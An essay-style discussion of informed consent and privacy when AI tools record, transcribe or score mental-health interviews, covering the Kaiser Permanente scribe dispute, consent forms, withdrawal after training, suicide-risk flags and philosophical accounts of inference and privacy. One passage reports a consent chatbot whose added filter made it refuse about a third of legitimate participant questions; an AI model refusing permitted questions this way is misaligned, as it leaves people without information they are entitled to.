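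Mohammadi and colleagues came fairly close to meeting all these conditions when they asked volunteers to talk to an AI interviewer. Before registering, participants received a form that described the study's aims, the AI-led interview, possible discomfort, how their data would be handled and how to complain. They could skip questions, stop the interview with an on-screen control or withdraw without giving a reason. They were unpaid and lost nothing by staying away, whereas a patient who has waited four months for an appointment would lose something by refusing.

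### Five permissions behind one signature

A single signature often covers recording the interview, transcribing it, inferring a condition or trait from it, reusing the data, and sharing the result. A reasonable person could agree to some of these but not others.

Recording is the most visible of the five, yet clinicians sometimes do it without the patient's agreement. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Molly Quinn realized an AI tool was capturing her therapy session after she had said she was not comfortable with it. "I felt completely violated," she said. Recording can also affect what patients say, and therefore the evidence available for analysis. In the survey by Lawrence and colleagues, 35% of patients said they would censor what they said about mental health if such a tool was running.

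Transcribing turns speech into searchable text, which may outlast the audio. ClearHealthCosts (2026) describes a change to SimplePractice's Note Taker, a tool that drafts therapists' notes. The tool keeps transcripts by default for anyone who enables it on or after June 16, 2026, though they can opt out. Earlier users have to opt in. Two clients could therefore agree to the same kind of recording but have quite different records kept.

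Agreement to notes is not agreement to inference. Of the 103 patients whom Lawrence and colleagues surveyed, 63% were comfortable with a tool that wrote routine notes, 43% with one that helped reason about treatment and only 30% with one that helped with diagnosis. Many patients who accept the recording would thus object to the assessment. (Whether an inference without permission is a wrong in itself is a further question, which the next section takes up.)

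Reuse means using the data for a purpose other than the original one, such as training a model. According to Proof News, the therapy platform Talkspace has told investors that it is building an AI therapy bot from a data bank of 140 million message exchanges. A client who wrote some of those messages to get help with a marriage may not object to the bot, but building it is a different purpose from the one they wrote for.

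Sharing can do the most damage to the individual. Proof News' *Woman's Talkspace therapy app sessions exposed in court* reports that Jennifer Kamrass wrote to her therapist about her marriage, finances and self-esteem. Two years later, her former employer produced in court a transcript of every word she had typed. No model had assessed her, but if one had, the employer might have produced her score as well.

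Each permission needs its own question, because a person who agrees to one may not agree to another. Some lawmakers want separate consent for at least the early steps. A California bill would ban recording or transcribing psychotherapy without specific consent, according to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026).

### The Kaiser Permanente dispute

Kaiser Permanente, a large US nonprofit health care organisation, announced in 2024 that it would introduce Abridge, a program that listens to appointments and drafts the clinician's notes. It is now available in 40 Kaiser hospitals and more than 600 medical offices. *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits* (The Markup, June 16, 2026) reports that Abridge records entire appointments, including therapy sessions. Kaiser's press release described it as "ambient listening technology" for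 capturing clinical notes.

Clinicians must get the patient's consent before they use the tool. Several of them told the reporters that the consent process does not explain how Kaiser handles the information, where and for how long it keeps recordings, or who has access. This is partly because the clinicians do not know. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a social worker in Oakland and a member of the union's bargaining committee, says that managers answered her questions about safeguards only by assuring her that Kaiser complies with the rules. Ligia Pacheco, a psychiatric social worker in Southern California, says Kaiser also refused her requests for an explanation. She says that when a colleague raised concerns, a supervisor replied that it was unprofessional to voice personal beliefs about AI at work.

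Marcucci-Morris, who represents colleagues in workplace investigations about late notes and heavy caseloads, also says that managers frequently recommend Abridge to them as a way to save time and avoid further discipline. She calls this coercive. She adds that patients may feel guilty about refusing, because clinicians learn to present the tool as something that reduces burnout and gives doctors more time with their families.

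Pacheco had a similar experience as a patient. Her doctor told her the app would be running and did not ask her permission. She refused, and the doctor stopped the recording but seemed uncomfortable with her afterwards. She later changed doctors.

Kaiser says that clinicians must obtain consent and that "no one is recorded without their knowledge and consent". It also says that it stores recordings for no more than 14 days, that the processing complies with HIPAA, the federal health privacy rules, and that it does not use the data to train AI models. In a later Proof News article, *Why AI Scribes, Widely Embraced By Doctors, Spook Therapists*, Kaiser spokesperson Vincent Staupe added that the tool is optional for clinicians and patients. When asked how long Kaiser keeps recordings and transcripts, Staupe gave no number this time, saying only "a limited period". Abridge's privacy policy lets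 the company de-identify conversations and use them to develop products, but Staupe said that Abridge does not train its models on Kaiser patients' data.

The complaints come from a small number of people, some of them union members in a contract dispute that included a one-day strike over AI in March. Lisa Whelan, a social worker in a Kaiser pain clinic, called the notes the tool drafts "pretty darn good", though she would like Kaiser to destroy each recording once she has finished the note. Kaiser's answer does not really contradict the main complaint, because patients can know about a recording and agree to it without knowing where it goes, and clinicians cannot explain this to them without having that information themselves.

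This dispute is about recording rather than machine diagnosis. Neither article reports an allegation that Abridge scores patients for depression or anything else, and Staupe said that no technology at Kaiser makes clinical decisions. In a separate complaint about automated assessment, the NUHW (2026), the union that represents these clinicians, told regulators in July 2026 that Kaiser was using a fully autonomous system to triage mental health patients. CalMatters' *Kaiser used an algorithm — not clinicians — to triage mental health patients* (2026) explains that this complaint is about an online "e-visit" tool. Patients fill in a questionnaire, so the tool does not analyse recorded therapy.

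### What patients understand and want

Kaiser researchers have reported that fewer than 0.5% of patients refuse the note-taking tool, over more than 2.5 million uses. Lawrence and colleagues cite this figure, but their own results are a reason not to read it as informed agreement. They showed their 103 patients two versions of a consent request. After the short version, which gave basic information about the technology, 84 patients (81.6%) agreed. After a longer version that covered the AI features, data storage and the companies involved, 57 (55.3%) agreed, about a third fewer.

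The answers came from a paid online survey, and people may behave differently in front of their doctor. The patients were all from one New York health system, and more than four in five had a college degree. Still, the drop is large enough that a clinic shouldn't treat a low refusal rate as proof that its patients are well informed.

Nearly all the patients rated how the tool uses the audio (96%), where the audio goes (96%) and who has access to it (98%) as important to their decision. More than three-quarters wanted to know whether talking about illegal activity in a recorded visit carried legal risks. And 59% did not want the vendor to have their data. This is a problem for any clinic whose tool runs on the vendor's computers, because the tool cannot work unless the vendor receives the data.

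People also worry about accuracy. *Patient Attitudes Toward Ambient Voice Technology* collected 1,330 comments about concerns before an academic medical center introduced such a tool. Of these comments, 39% mentioned the accuracy of the notes, 15% mentioned privacy and security, and 13% mentioned a dislike of being recorded.

In *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways*, many physicians reported that they struggled to answer questions about data storage, access and breaches. Lawrence and colleagues propose informing patients before the visit, perhaps through their online account, and then confirming their consent in the room. They would also keep this consent separate from the general treatment form and let patients agree to some uses and not others, for example to recording routine visits but not mental health assessments. One physician they interviewed objected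 that explaining it all is "a waste of time" when every second of a visit counts. Explaining it before the visit would partly address this objection, though one interviewee pointed out that people sometimes agree to such forms without reading them.

### What a consent form should state

*A Large Language Model–Based System for Depression Symptom Identification* (Alotaibi, Sas and Rahmani, 2026) describes DepressionSymp, a system that sorts phrases in a person's writing into categories. In a first round of 90-minute workshops, six mental health practitioners marked up posts from an online forum and compared their choices with the model's. They thought the model too often filed social withdrawal, money trouble and major life changes under "lifestyle", when these could be indirect signs of depression. The researchers expanded the system from five categories to ten, and eight other practitioners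 reviewed the new version.

From this work they draw three things that a client should learn before consenting: the system examines only written language, it may interpret some symptoms from indirect or implied expressions, and a practitioner reviews every output before anyone uses it in a decision. The first matters because practitioners rely on tone, appearance and body language, none of which the model receives. The second follows from the redesign, since a system that picks up more indirect signs also infers more that the client never stated.

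The third is a promise about the clinic, rather than a fact about the software, that practitioners will review the outputs. If they are too busy to do so, the person has consented on the basis of a false statement in the form.

One practitioner suggested letting clients read the symptom summary and dispute it before anyone uses it to make a decision. This seems a good idea, since often only the client knows whether "I stopped going out" was because of depression or a broken ankle.

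The study is a limited guide to consent because it took the views of 14 practitioners and no clients, and its material was forum posts rather than interviews. The three statements also leave out most of what the patients in New York asked for. A usable form would add where the recording goes, who can see the result, how often the model is wrong, whether anyone will train a model on the data, and the deadline for withdrawing.

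### Old recordings and new methods

People usually consent to research years before some of the methods applied to their data exist. Hussain, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Language-based personality assessment from life narratives*, trained models on interviews with 1,408 older adults from an ageing study in St. Louis. Six months later, Arumugam and colleagues used a different language model on the same archive. The participants had joined a study of personality and filled in a questionnaire about their own, so estimating personality from their stories is close to what they agreed to. Building a program that can score strangers is further from it. Searching the stories for early signs of dementia would be further still, and the result might matter a great deal to the speaker.

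Broad wording in a consent form makes reuse easier. According to *When Consistency Becomes Bias* (2026), the consent form for DAIC-WOZ, a standard collection of interviews for research on detecting depression, included an option to allow data sharing for research. "Research" plausibly includes methods that did not exist at the time, but it much less clearly includes a commercial hiring tool whose developer learned from those interviews.

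Sometimes people's data are reused without new consent or review by an ethics committee. *A Human-Governed Clinical Informatics Framework for Safe AI-Assisted Mental Health Counseling* drew on a public collection of counselling sessions. The participants had consented to the use of their information when the collection was made, and its creators had replaced the names of people, schools and hospitals with markers. Local rules exempted the new study from ethics-board approval because the data were anonymized and public. The risk was small here, since the researchers worked mainly from documentation and a summary table, but the same reasoning could exempt a far more intrusive analysis of anonymized, public data.

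Researchers can do better with new recordings without much difficulty. Panfilova and colleagues told their interviewees that they would de-identify the transcripts and use them to evaluate automated interviewers. *Lived experiences of patients using positive airway pressure (PAP) therapy* describes a trial of breathing-machine treatment in which researchers plan to process anonymized interviews with a language model and record the percentage of patients who consent. That figure would be useful to other researchers because it would show how often people object when asked.

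### People who cannot freely decide

A job applicant may understand everything about the analysis and still be unable to refuse it, because refusing could end the application. An employer can offer an ordinary interview to anyone who declines, but applicants cannot check whether declining counted against them. Consent therefore does little to justify the analysis. The employer would need other grounds, such as the assessment's relevance to the job and its accuracy, and the personality results so far provide little support for these.

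With adolescents, researchers normally ask a parent for consent and the young person for assent, meaning their own agreement. *Characterizing proximal risk for depressive symptoms and suicidal ideation*, the protocol of a study of cannabis use, provides forms for both. Analysing an interview complicates this because the parent may want the result. A sixteen-year-old might talk openly to a researcher about drugs or sexuality because no parent is in the room. The form should therefore state what the parents will learn, and the adolescent should hear this before the first question. A parent's consent should not be enough if the adolescent refuses and the analysis is not needed for care.

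Some patients' capacity to consent changes from day to day. Junior doctors in *Exploring the Potential of Ambient AI for Inpatient Documentation* pointed out that hospital patients with dementia or acute delirium may be unable to consent to a recording. A person in a manic episode may agree eagerly and regret it a week later. The analysis can usually wait, so a clinic could ask for consent during a clear period, ask again after the episode and only then run the model. If capacity does not return, whoever lawfully decides for the patient could reasonably accept an analysis that helps with the patient's own care. Training a product on the recording is different because it benefits other people.

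Interviews also reveal information about people who aren't present. The participants in the St. Louis interviews described influential individuals in their lives, and a daughter who says that her father drank and stayed in bed for weeks gives a model enough to guess his diagnosis. He hasn't agreed to this and can't correct her account. Therapists have always heard such stories, and requiring a signature from every relative would make therapy impossible. A workable rule is that the speaker's consent covers using the story to understand the speaker, but not scoring the father or keeping his name in a training set.

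### Can a person withdraw after training?

Most consent forms include a right to withdraw, but its effect depends on how the researchers have used the transcript. If they only put it in a prompt, they can delete the transcript and the score, and the model is unchanged, provided the company that runs the model did not keep a copy of the transcript for training.

The method Arumugam and colleagues used keeps the large language model fixed and trains only smaller networks on the embeddings. To remove a participant, the researchers would delete one embedding and retrain the smaller networks.

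Hussain and colleagues adjusted the language model itself. To test it, they split the participants into five groups and, for each of the five personality traits, trained a model five times, leaving out a different group each time. Each person's interview was therefore used to train 20 of the 25 models. If someone withdrew, those 20 could be retrained, because the model is small by current standards. Retraining a very large model on millions of conversations whenever someone withdraws would be prohibitively expensive for a company. Researchers have proposed ways to remove the influence of single records without full retraining, but it is hard to verify that they have worked.

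Researchers also cannot take back published findings. An honest consent form would therefore give a date until which the researchers can remove everything. After that date, they can delete the recording and leave it out of future training, but they cannot undo the training of existing models. Lawrence and colleagues likewise want clinics to explain the limits on withdrawal clearly.

Mohammadi and colleagues avoided asking for names and contact details at registration, which protects participants' privacy. But a participant who later wants a transcript deleted needs a way to show which one is theirs, so a study of this kind should give each person a private code.

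### Can anyone consent to what nobody can foresee?

Some critics would object that informed consent to interview analysis is practically unattainable. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) describes an "inference gap" between what people disclose and what others can derive from it. A conversation about poor sleep or stress at work may reveal psychiatric history, income or medication, and users cannot reasonably be expected to anticipate this. Critics could add that consent requires the researcher to disclose what the analysis may reveal, but the researcher cannot know this, because it depends partly on models that do not exist yet.

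The argument conflates what someone could infer from a transcript with what a particular organisation will infer. Nobody can list everything a transcript could reveal, but a clinic knows whether it plans to estimate depression severity, and can promise to estimate nothing else. Patients consent to operations without foreseeing every complication, because they know what the surgeon intends to do and what kinds of things can go wrong. The argument does succeed against open-ended wording such as "we may analyse your data to improve our services", which gives the person nothing definite to agree to. It is also a serious objection to indefinite storage, since a promise made today may not bind whoever holds the transcript in ten years.

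One option is tiered consent, where the form lists the five permissions separately and offers further choices under reuse, such as academic research only. This gives people more control, but it also makes the form longer, and tired or depressed people may tick every box to get to the end.

With renewed consent, researchers ask participants again when something changes. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure* proposes building privacy information into the conversation, so that users can reconsider as it becomes more sensitive. The primary care study similarly suggests that clinics have visible pause controls and a sign that shows when recording is on. Both proposals help during the interview. To put an interview to a new use five years later, researchers need a way to reach participants and have to decide how to treat those who don't reply. Treating no reply as a refusal is safer for participants,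 though it would shrink many archives.

Before the interview, a comprehension check can be done in which the person explains in their own words what the program will estimate, whether it can be wrong and who will see the result. If they think the program only produces notes, the interviewer explains again. The check takes a few minutes and would catch the most serious misunderstandings, but it doesn't help someone who understands well and feels unable to refuse.

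A chatbot might answer questions that people are embarrassed to ask a doctor. Giorgi and colleagues built one for a study of cognitive impairment and tested it on 36 legitimate questions and 100 that it should refuse, including ethically inappropriate and off-topic ones. It refused 97% of the questions it should refuse but answered only 69% of the legitimate ones. GPT-4, working directly from the consent document, refused 90% and answered all the legitimate questions. An added filter had raised the chatbot's correct refusals from 94% to 97% but cut its useful answers from 86% to 69%. The filter seems a poor choice for a low-risk study, because refusing a fair question leaves the participant no better informed. Research staff rated the answers, and the team has yet to test the chatbot with participants. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the trade-off may have improved.

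For archives, the most practical approach is consent to a class of uses, combined with independent review. The person agrees, for example, to "research on mental health by universities", and a committee decides whether each new project belongs to that class and whether its risks are acceptable. The person knows who will judge future analyses and by what rule, though not what those analyses will be. This only works if the committee sees each project. An automatic exemption for anonymized data removes the safeguard meant to make up for what the person wasn't told.

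### When the model finds something nobody asked about

Suppose a researcher uses a model to estimate personality from interviews about work, and the model flags a risk of suicide in one transcript. The speaker did not ask for a suicide risk assessment, and the researcher did not set out to make one.

Some questionnaire studies avoid having to respond to suicidal thoughts by not asking about them. The PHQ-8 is the nine-question PHQ-9 without its last item, which concerns thoughts of death and self-harm, and researchers often choose it when nobody would be available to respond. In an open interview, people may raise the subject themselves. Researchers could tell the model to ignore any mention of suicide so that they never learn of it, but this is hard to defend to the family of someone who had spoken about it plainly.

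The closest published guidance is for studies that question people at risk repeatedly through their phones. Nock, Kleiman and colleagues (2020), in *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies*, brought together scientists, clinicians, ethicists, lawyers and people with experience of suicidal thoughts. The panel answered a survey, met for a day and then answered a revised survey, which 21 of them completed. They counted 70% as agreement. Ten items passed that mark as things to tell participants during consent:

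| What participants should learn | Share of experts |
|---|---|
| Whether their answers can trigger follow-up, including a breach of confidentiality | 100% |
| That they should not rely on the study to keep them safe | 100% |
| Who will have access to their data, including outside software developers | 100% |
| How often researchers will check the answers | 95% |
| When researchers may end their participation | 95% |
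| Whom to contact in a crisis | 95% |
| That the technology can fail | 95% |
| That a follow-up does not automatically mean hospital | 90% |
| What others will learn if researchers break confidentiality | 90% |
| What monitoring and interventions will take place | 76% |

The last item got less support because some experts feared that people who know the details of the monitoring might get around it.

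94% of the panel thought the team should contact a person at high risk directly. When a risk is imminent, 94% wanted a response within 24 hours and 72% wanted one within 12. The panel thought automated messages were enough for low or moderate risk and for anonymous studies. Members were evenly split on whether to call the emergency services for a welfare check. Some thought this should be the last option, partly because police contact more often ends in force or death for people from ethnic minorities.

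The experts could not agree on how to determine a person's level of risk, but they agreed on asking about the desire to die, intent, a plan and access to the means. An interview about work is unlikely to cover any of these, so a model's flag is much weaker evidence than a person's answers to those questions.

Later studies differ on whether to respond to warnings in real time. *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts* describes a team in China that contacted participants within 15 minutes of a warning and called their parents if there was no answer after another 15. *SIMON* does not respond in real time, because there is no agreed measure of acute risk and because the phones upload data only over Wi-Fi. Participants are told this in advance and see helpline details throughout the four weeks. Either policy can be defended if participants know about it, but it is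 dangerous for them to believe that somebody is monitoring them when nobody is.

False alarms are a serious problem when a model flags risk. If 20 of 1,000 people interviewed are at serious risk, a model that catches 80% of them and correctly clears 90% of the others would flag 16 people who are at risk and 98 who are not. Only about one flag in seven would be right. The practitioners who worked with Alotaibi and colleagues called risk the most ethically sensitive part of the system, and one said she would trust the system if it left risk out. Words alone can be ambiguous, since "I just want peace" may be a warning or a complaint about noisy neighbours.

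*Opening the Black Box of Daily Life in Nonsuicidal Self-injury Research* warns that contacting participants every time they report self-injury may discourage them from reporting it.

The speaker should therefore get a prompt conversation with a trained person who asks the direct questions that the interview left out. For the 98 people in the example who were not at risk, a considerate phone call is a small burden, but a police visit or a message to an employer would be a large one. A model's flag alone does not justify either. Old recordings call for more judgement, since a crisis from six years ago has passed one way or another, but a researcher who finds a clear statement of intent in last week's interview should act without waiting for the paper to be published.

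The right not to know, a person's claim to be spared information about their own health, has more weight when nothing is urgent. Someone who took part in a personality study may not want to hear that a model's output suggests they are prone to psychosis, especially when the estimate is weak and little can be done about it. The consent form can ask in advance whether participants want to be told about such findings, and researchers should respect a no. The form should also make clear that researchers may still call a participant who seems to be in immediate danger, even if that person said no. The caller can ask how the person is without disclosing the model's result.

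The team can do none of this if it cannot reach the speaker. A study that collects no contact details, as was largely true of Mohammadi and colleagues', has to build its safeguards into the interview, with a stop control and crisis information on the screen. If a conversation shows that a flag was wrong, somebody should also correct the record, because the next clinician who opens the file may see the flag without learning about the conversation.

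## Does inferring a mental condition invade privacy when the words were freely given?

Suppose a woman called Ruth mentions in passing that she has left her choir and no longer phones her sister. Four people might each conclude that she is depressed. A friend notices over coffee that she seems low. A clinician, listening for such signs, hears the remark in an appointment. An employer records her job interview and runs a model over the transcript. A researcher finds her life story in an archive, years after she told it for a study of ageing, and scores it for depression. Each time, Ruth chose her words freely but never said she was depressed.

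The argument that these listeners invade her privacy runs as follows:

1. Ruth has a claim to decide who learns of her mental condition.
2. A sound inference lets someone learn it.
3. Speaking about another subject does not waive the claim.
4. So anyone who infers her condition without her permission infringes the claim.

In *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, Rumbold and Wilson (2018) use "infringe" in a weaker sense than "violate". They say that an act infringes a right if it goes against the right, and violates it only if it is also wrong all things considered. A detective who looks into a suspect's private life infringes the suspect's right to privacy but may be justified in doing so.

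Rumbold and Wilson begin with Radar, an app launched in 2014 by Samaritans, a suicide-prevention charity in the UK and Ireland. Radar scanned the public tweets of everyone a user followed and alerted the user if somebody seemed to be having a tough time. The people who wrote the tweets were neither told nor asked. Samaritans explained that the tweets were public, "so user privacy is not an issue". A petition against the app appeared within a couple of days, and nine days after the launch Samaritans took it offline for good. Many people clearly did not think that posting a tweet publicly settled whether Radar could invade the writer's privacy, though their anger doesn't prove that it wronged anyone.

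### Can anyone have a claim over what others know?

Whether the first premise is true depends partly on what privacy is. On a control account, people have privacy to the extent they control access to information about themselves. Rumbold and Wilson use a version by the philosopher Andrei Marmor, in which the right to privacy protects a reasonable measure of control over how we present ourselves to different people. Ruth can tell her friend that she is miserable and still appear composed at a job interview, but the employer's model takes that choice away from her.

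*Don't Look* (Munch, 2021) describes a problem that Judith Jarvis Thomson, whose 1975 article shaped much of this debate, saw in the view that privacy is control. On that view, merely owning a device that can X-ray other people's safes would violate their privacy, because they could no longer decide whether the owner looks. An employer with the transcript and access to a suitable model is in much the same position, even before running the model. *To Believe, or Not to Believe* (Munch and Mainz, 2023) discusses a newer version of the control account that avoids this result. On this version, people keep control as long as the information doesn't flow to anyone or, if it does, they are the proper source of the flow.

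On access accounts, privacy depends instead on what others actually find out. Munch and Mainz argue that a person has privacy about a matter as long as nobody perceives it or forms a well-supported belief about it. In one of their examples, someone learns from a third person that A has a mental illness and justifiably believes it, so A loses privacy. By this test, Ruth loses some privacy to the friend and the clinician, but none to a researcher who scores 1,400 interviews and looks only at the averages.

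But a person can lose privacy without being wronged. Ruth also loses privacy when she tells her friend a secret. The full title of Munch's *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy* adds that the agency "might have violated your right to privacy", so a person can also be wronged without losing privacy. We can use an access account to work out what the listeners learned, but not whether they were entitled to learn it.

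Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that information should flow according to the norms of the setting where it was given. In Rumbold and Wilson's summary, those norms depend on the type of information, the roles of the subject, sender and recipient, and the terms on which the information passes between them. The norms of a job interview let an employer ask about Ruth's skills and work history, but they do not let the employer look for a psychiatric condition, which is a clinician's job.

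But norms can change for bad reasons. If every large employer screened applicants for depression, applicants would come to expect it. Rumbold and Wilson face a similar problem, because they too rely on reasonable expectations. Someone in an English village might publish a photo of an Orthodox Jewish neighbour with her hair down, without realising that she considers it private. Rumbold and Wilson answer that we should also consider minority norms and what the person's other behaviour suggests. That helps the neighbour, but not applicants who expect screening only because they can't avoid it. Their expectation shouldn't count against them.

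Other critics reject the first premise. Thomson held that we can violate someone's right to privacy by looking or listening, but not "by simply knowing something about him". Persson and Savulescu, in *The impossibility of a moral right to privacy* (2022), argue that acquiring information is something that happens in us, not an action, so others can have rights only against how we get information and how we use it.

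This argument is persuasive about the friend, who only listened, but much less so about the employer, because somebody had to upload the transcript, choose a model and ask for a score. The first premise therefore still holds in a narrower form, which is that Ruth has a claim that others not take deliberate steps to discover her mental condition without her permission.

Personality is a harder case. Rumbold and Wilson say that the right to privacy does not cover judgements of character, such as whether someone is wise or modest, because other people make those judgements for themselves. An interviewer who finds Ruth disorganised has made such a judgement. A Big Five score is somewhat different because it usually predicts how she would describe herself on a questionnaire, so inferring it is closer to reading answers she never shared.

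### When the inference is uncertain or false

A model gives the employer, at best, a probability that someone has a condition. Munch gives a simple form of this reasoning: most Fs are Gs, this person is an F, so this person is probably a G. Such reasoning can justify high confidence, but perhaps never outright belief. If invading someone's privacy means coming to know something about them, the employer may not have invaded it.

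Munch replies by comparing such an inference with X-raying a private safe. The reasons for objecting to the X-ray, such as the danger that somebody will misuse what they find, also apply to a good statistical guess. An employer does not need certainty to reject an applicant. In the invented screening example from earlier, a flag raised the chance of depression from 14.6% to 43%. That would not justify believing that Ruth is depressed, but an employer might still choose an equally good candidate over her.

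Most current tools are far less reliable than an X-ray, though, which weakens the comparison. An employer would learn almost nothing from a personality score based on the Kent State interviews. The privacy objection therefore becomes stronger as models improve. With a poor model, Ruth's main complaint is that she might lose a job because of a meaningless number.

If the inference is false, the score has revealed no fact about Ruth's mental health. She may have stopped phoning her sister because the sister moved in with her, and left the choir because rehearsals clashed with a new evening class. In *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* (2022), Mainz finds it strange to say that producing a false belief about someone violates their privacy. If the employer repeats the claim to others, Ruth's complaint is closer to one of defamation, and if she loses the job because of the inference, she has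 been treated unfairly.

The belief itself may also wrong someone. In *A Tale of Two Doctrines*, Basu (2021) distinguishes two ways morality might bear on belief. According to moral encroachment, morality affects whether a belief is justified. For example, a belief might need more evidence if a mistake would seriously harm someone. According to doxastic wronging, beliefs can wrong people because our relationships consist partly in what we believe about each other. Ruth might reasonably be hurt that her oldest friend concluded from one remark about a choir that she was ill, even if the friend never acted on that belief. The employer hardly has a relationship with her, so the demand for more evidence fits that case better.

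Many philosophers deny that a mere thought can violate anybody's rights. Mainz agrees, arguing for example that racist thoughts violate no rights until they lead to discrimination. Munch argues that privacy can require us to suspend judgement about other people's private affairs, but concedes that this assumes we have some direct control over our beliefs, which is controversial. The dispute matters less for a model's output, because the output is not a belief until somebody accepts it.

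Ruth may have a privacy complaint even if the score is wrong. Munch argues that trying to get private information can be objectionable because of what the attempt might have uncovered, even if it uncovered nothing anyone could abuse. Someone who searches Ruth's desk has wronged her even if the drawers are empty. By the same reasoning, an employer who screens 300 applicants has searched all 300, including the healthy ones. This explains why even an applicant who got the job could object, which is harder to explain as defamation or unfair treatment.

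### What does Ruth give away by speaking?

Thomson thought that people can waive their right to privacy by accident, for example by leaving a private picture where a visitor would find it hard to miss. Rumbold and Wilson point out that the same logic would cover anything the visitor could work out from the picture. They reject Thomson's view because people can only waive a right on purpose. An accident can only make it impossible for others to fulfil some of their duties. If a couple quarrel loudly with the windows open, their neighbour can't help hearing them, but can still avoid listening for the details or passing them on.

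They think Ruth keeps her right over anything that she would not have wanted to reveal and didn't know others could infer from her words. They illustrate this with Annabel, a famous actress who posts her DNA online to support medical research, unaware that a specialist could find a rare disorder in it. A researcher finds the disorder and tells the newspapers. Most people would agree that he has wronged her.

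In a second version, Annabel chats to Sherlock Holmes at a party, and he deduces the disorder from her stories. Rumbold and Wilson accept that Holmes infringes her right to privacy merely by trying to deduce it. This version most resembles interview analysis, since a language model also works from what people say about other things.

One objection is that everyone makes inferences like Holmes's, so if he infringes a right, the rest of us often do too. We notice a colleague's new clothes and good mood and guess that they are in a new relationship, or realise over a family meal that a sister has lost her job. Rumbold and Wilson reply that nobody has a duty to avoid an inference they can't help making, and that the duty covers only information we have reason to think the person wants to keep private. Ruth's friend noticed her low mood without trying, and Ruth may even have meant her to notice.

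Mainz thinks these concessions don't go far enough. He defends what he calls the Inference Principle, under which anyone who obtains information legitimately may infer whatever they like from it without violating anyone's right to privacy. Suppose Smith tells his friend Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis. Tom infers that Smith's kidneys are not working properly, though Smith doesn't know that dialysis implies this. Every step Tom took was legitimate, so it is hard to see how he could have violated Smith's right to privacy.

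Mainz argues that using a computer to draw the inference makes no difference. In Mainz's example, Jones keeps boring his neighbour Tim with technical details about his pickup truck. Tim, a data scientist, has trained a model on public data and found that owners of such trucks usually vote Republican. If Rumbold and Wilson were right, and Tim knew he couldn't help inferring how Jones votes, he would have to look away from the truck or cover his ears. Mainz also doubts that waivers must be intentional, because if consent is an act of communication, people can communicate more than they meant to.

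Mainz is right about the friend, and about a clinician whom Ruth has asked for help. His principle is a much weaker defence of the employer, because he makes an exception in a footnote. Suppose Tom had asked Smith for the information knowing what he would infer from it, and knowing that Smith was unaware of this and would have objected. Mainz says Tom might then have obtained the information by deception, and if so the principle would not apply. An employer who asks Ruth about a difficult week so that a model can secretly check her for depression is doing what Tom does in this example.

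The archive raises a different problem, because people often share information on certain terms. Rumbold and Wilson describe a neighbour who has a key to water the garden and uses it to swim in the pool. The neighbour obtained the key honestly, but the swim still violates the owner's rights. Similarly, a researcher who obtained Ruth's story honestly may still wrong her by using it in ways she did not agree to.

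Mainz could call this a broken agreement instead of an invasion of privacy. The distinction would matter if the transcript reached someone who had never agreed to any terms, because that person would have no agreement to break.

### Predictions made from other people's data

So far the dispute has been between Ruth and whoever is listening. Mühlhoff (2021), in *Predictive privacy*, points out that a prediction about one person depends on data from many others. In the paper's notation, a model is a function

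P_W: D_i → A_i

where D_i is what the organisation already has about person i, A_i is its estimate of something it doesn't know, and W is the training data. Here D_i is Ruth's transcript and A_i her estimated depression. Her remark about the choir is informative only because W contains people who said similar things and whose condition somebody recorded. They may all have consented, and they may all be anonymous. Ruth cannot protect herself by keeping her own data out of W.

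The model has learned a pattern in a population, so for any one person it supports only a range of possibilities with different probabilities. Treating Ruth as depressed means assuming that one of these possibilities is true. Mühlhoff calls this step from the population to the individual the "prediction gap".

Mühlhoff defines a violation of predictive privacy as predicting sensitive information about a person from the data of many others, against that person's will or without their knowledge, when the prediction leads to decisions that affect anyone's well-being or freedom. The prediction need not be accurate, and no human has to read it. The definition therefore covers an automatic rejection that no recruiter looks at, while a definition that requires someone to access the information would not.

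Mühlhoff's definition doesn't cover an employer who runs the model out of curiosity, reads that Ruth is probably depressed and hires her anyway, though Ruth would surely mind. Mühlhoff included the condition about decisions for practical reasons and leaves open whether a prediction alone could be a violation. In *New article in Big Data & Society (open access)*, which announces a later paper, Mühlhoff argues for protecting predictive privacy as a good in its own right.

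Mainz discusses a similar case, in which Facebook uses people's posts to infer the politics of a friend who has no account. He argues that we learn about people from their friends all the time, and that doing it on a large scale or more accurately makes no difference in principle. If Facebook does wrong, it may be by using the result to manipulate voters. Mainz and Mühlhoff agree that much of the harm comes from what happens after the prediction, but they disagree about whether to call the prediction a privacy violation.

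### Which feature changes the verdict?

The four listeners differ in several ways at once, so it helps to change one feature at a time.

The number of interviews a researcher scores matters less than one might expect. Scoring 1,400 interviews does no more to Ruth than scoring ten, but picking out hers alone because she lives next door is worse. If the practice is wrong for other reasons, though, scoring more interviews harms more people.

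A bad inference does more harm when it is kept on record. The friend will probably change her mind when Ruth is cheerful the following week, but a score in a personnel file stays the same and can reach people who have never met Ruth.

Telling applicants about the model in advance helps, because the employer no longer deceives anyone, but it isn't always enough. Ruth, like any job applicant, still can't freely refuse.

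How much Ruth stands to lose depends on how much power the person making the inference has over her. If her friend is also her manager, there is still nothing wrong with noticing that she is feeling low, but it would be wrong to hold it against her when deciding on a promotion. The researcher has little power over her, as long as her individual score never reaches an employer or insurer.

Purpose makes the biggest difference. If Ruth mentions the choir at an appointment about tiredness, her doctor ought to consider depression, and she would have reason to complain if the doctor didn't. But the same doctor might hear the same remark while examining her knee for an insurance claim, and add "probably depressed" to the report. Ruth gave no explicit permission in either case, and both notes go on file. But the first inference serves her reason for seeing the doctor, while the second could be used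 against her.

The original argument is therefore too broad. If it were right, the friend, who has done nothing wrong, and a clinician who is trying to help would both be at fault. It does hold for the employer, who deliberately looks for a condition that Ruth had no reason to think she was revealing, and does so for a purpose that may harm her. Whether it holds for the researcher depends on what Ruth agreed to and who can see her score.

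### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt propose a new data protection right that does not require settling whether inference itself invades privacy. The Oxford Internet Institute's *A right to reasonable inferences* summarises their proposal, which concerns "high risk inferences". These invade privacy or damage reputation, and are hard to verify because they are predictions or opinions. A depression score from a job interview clearly fits this definition.

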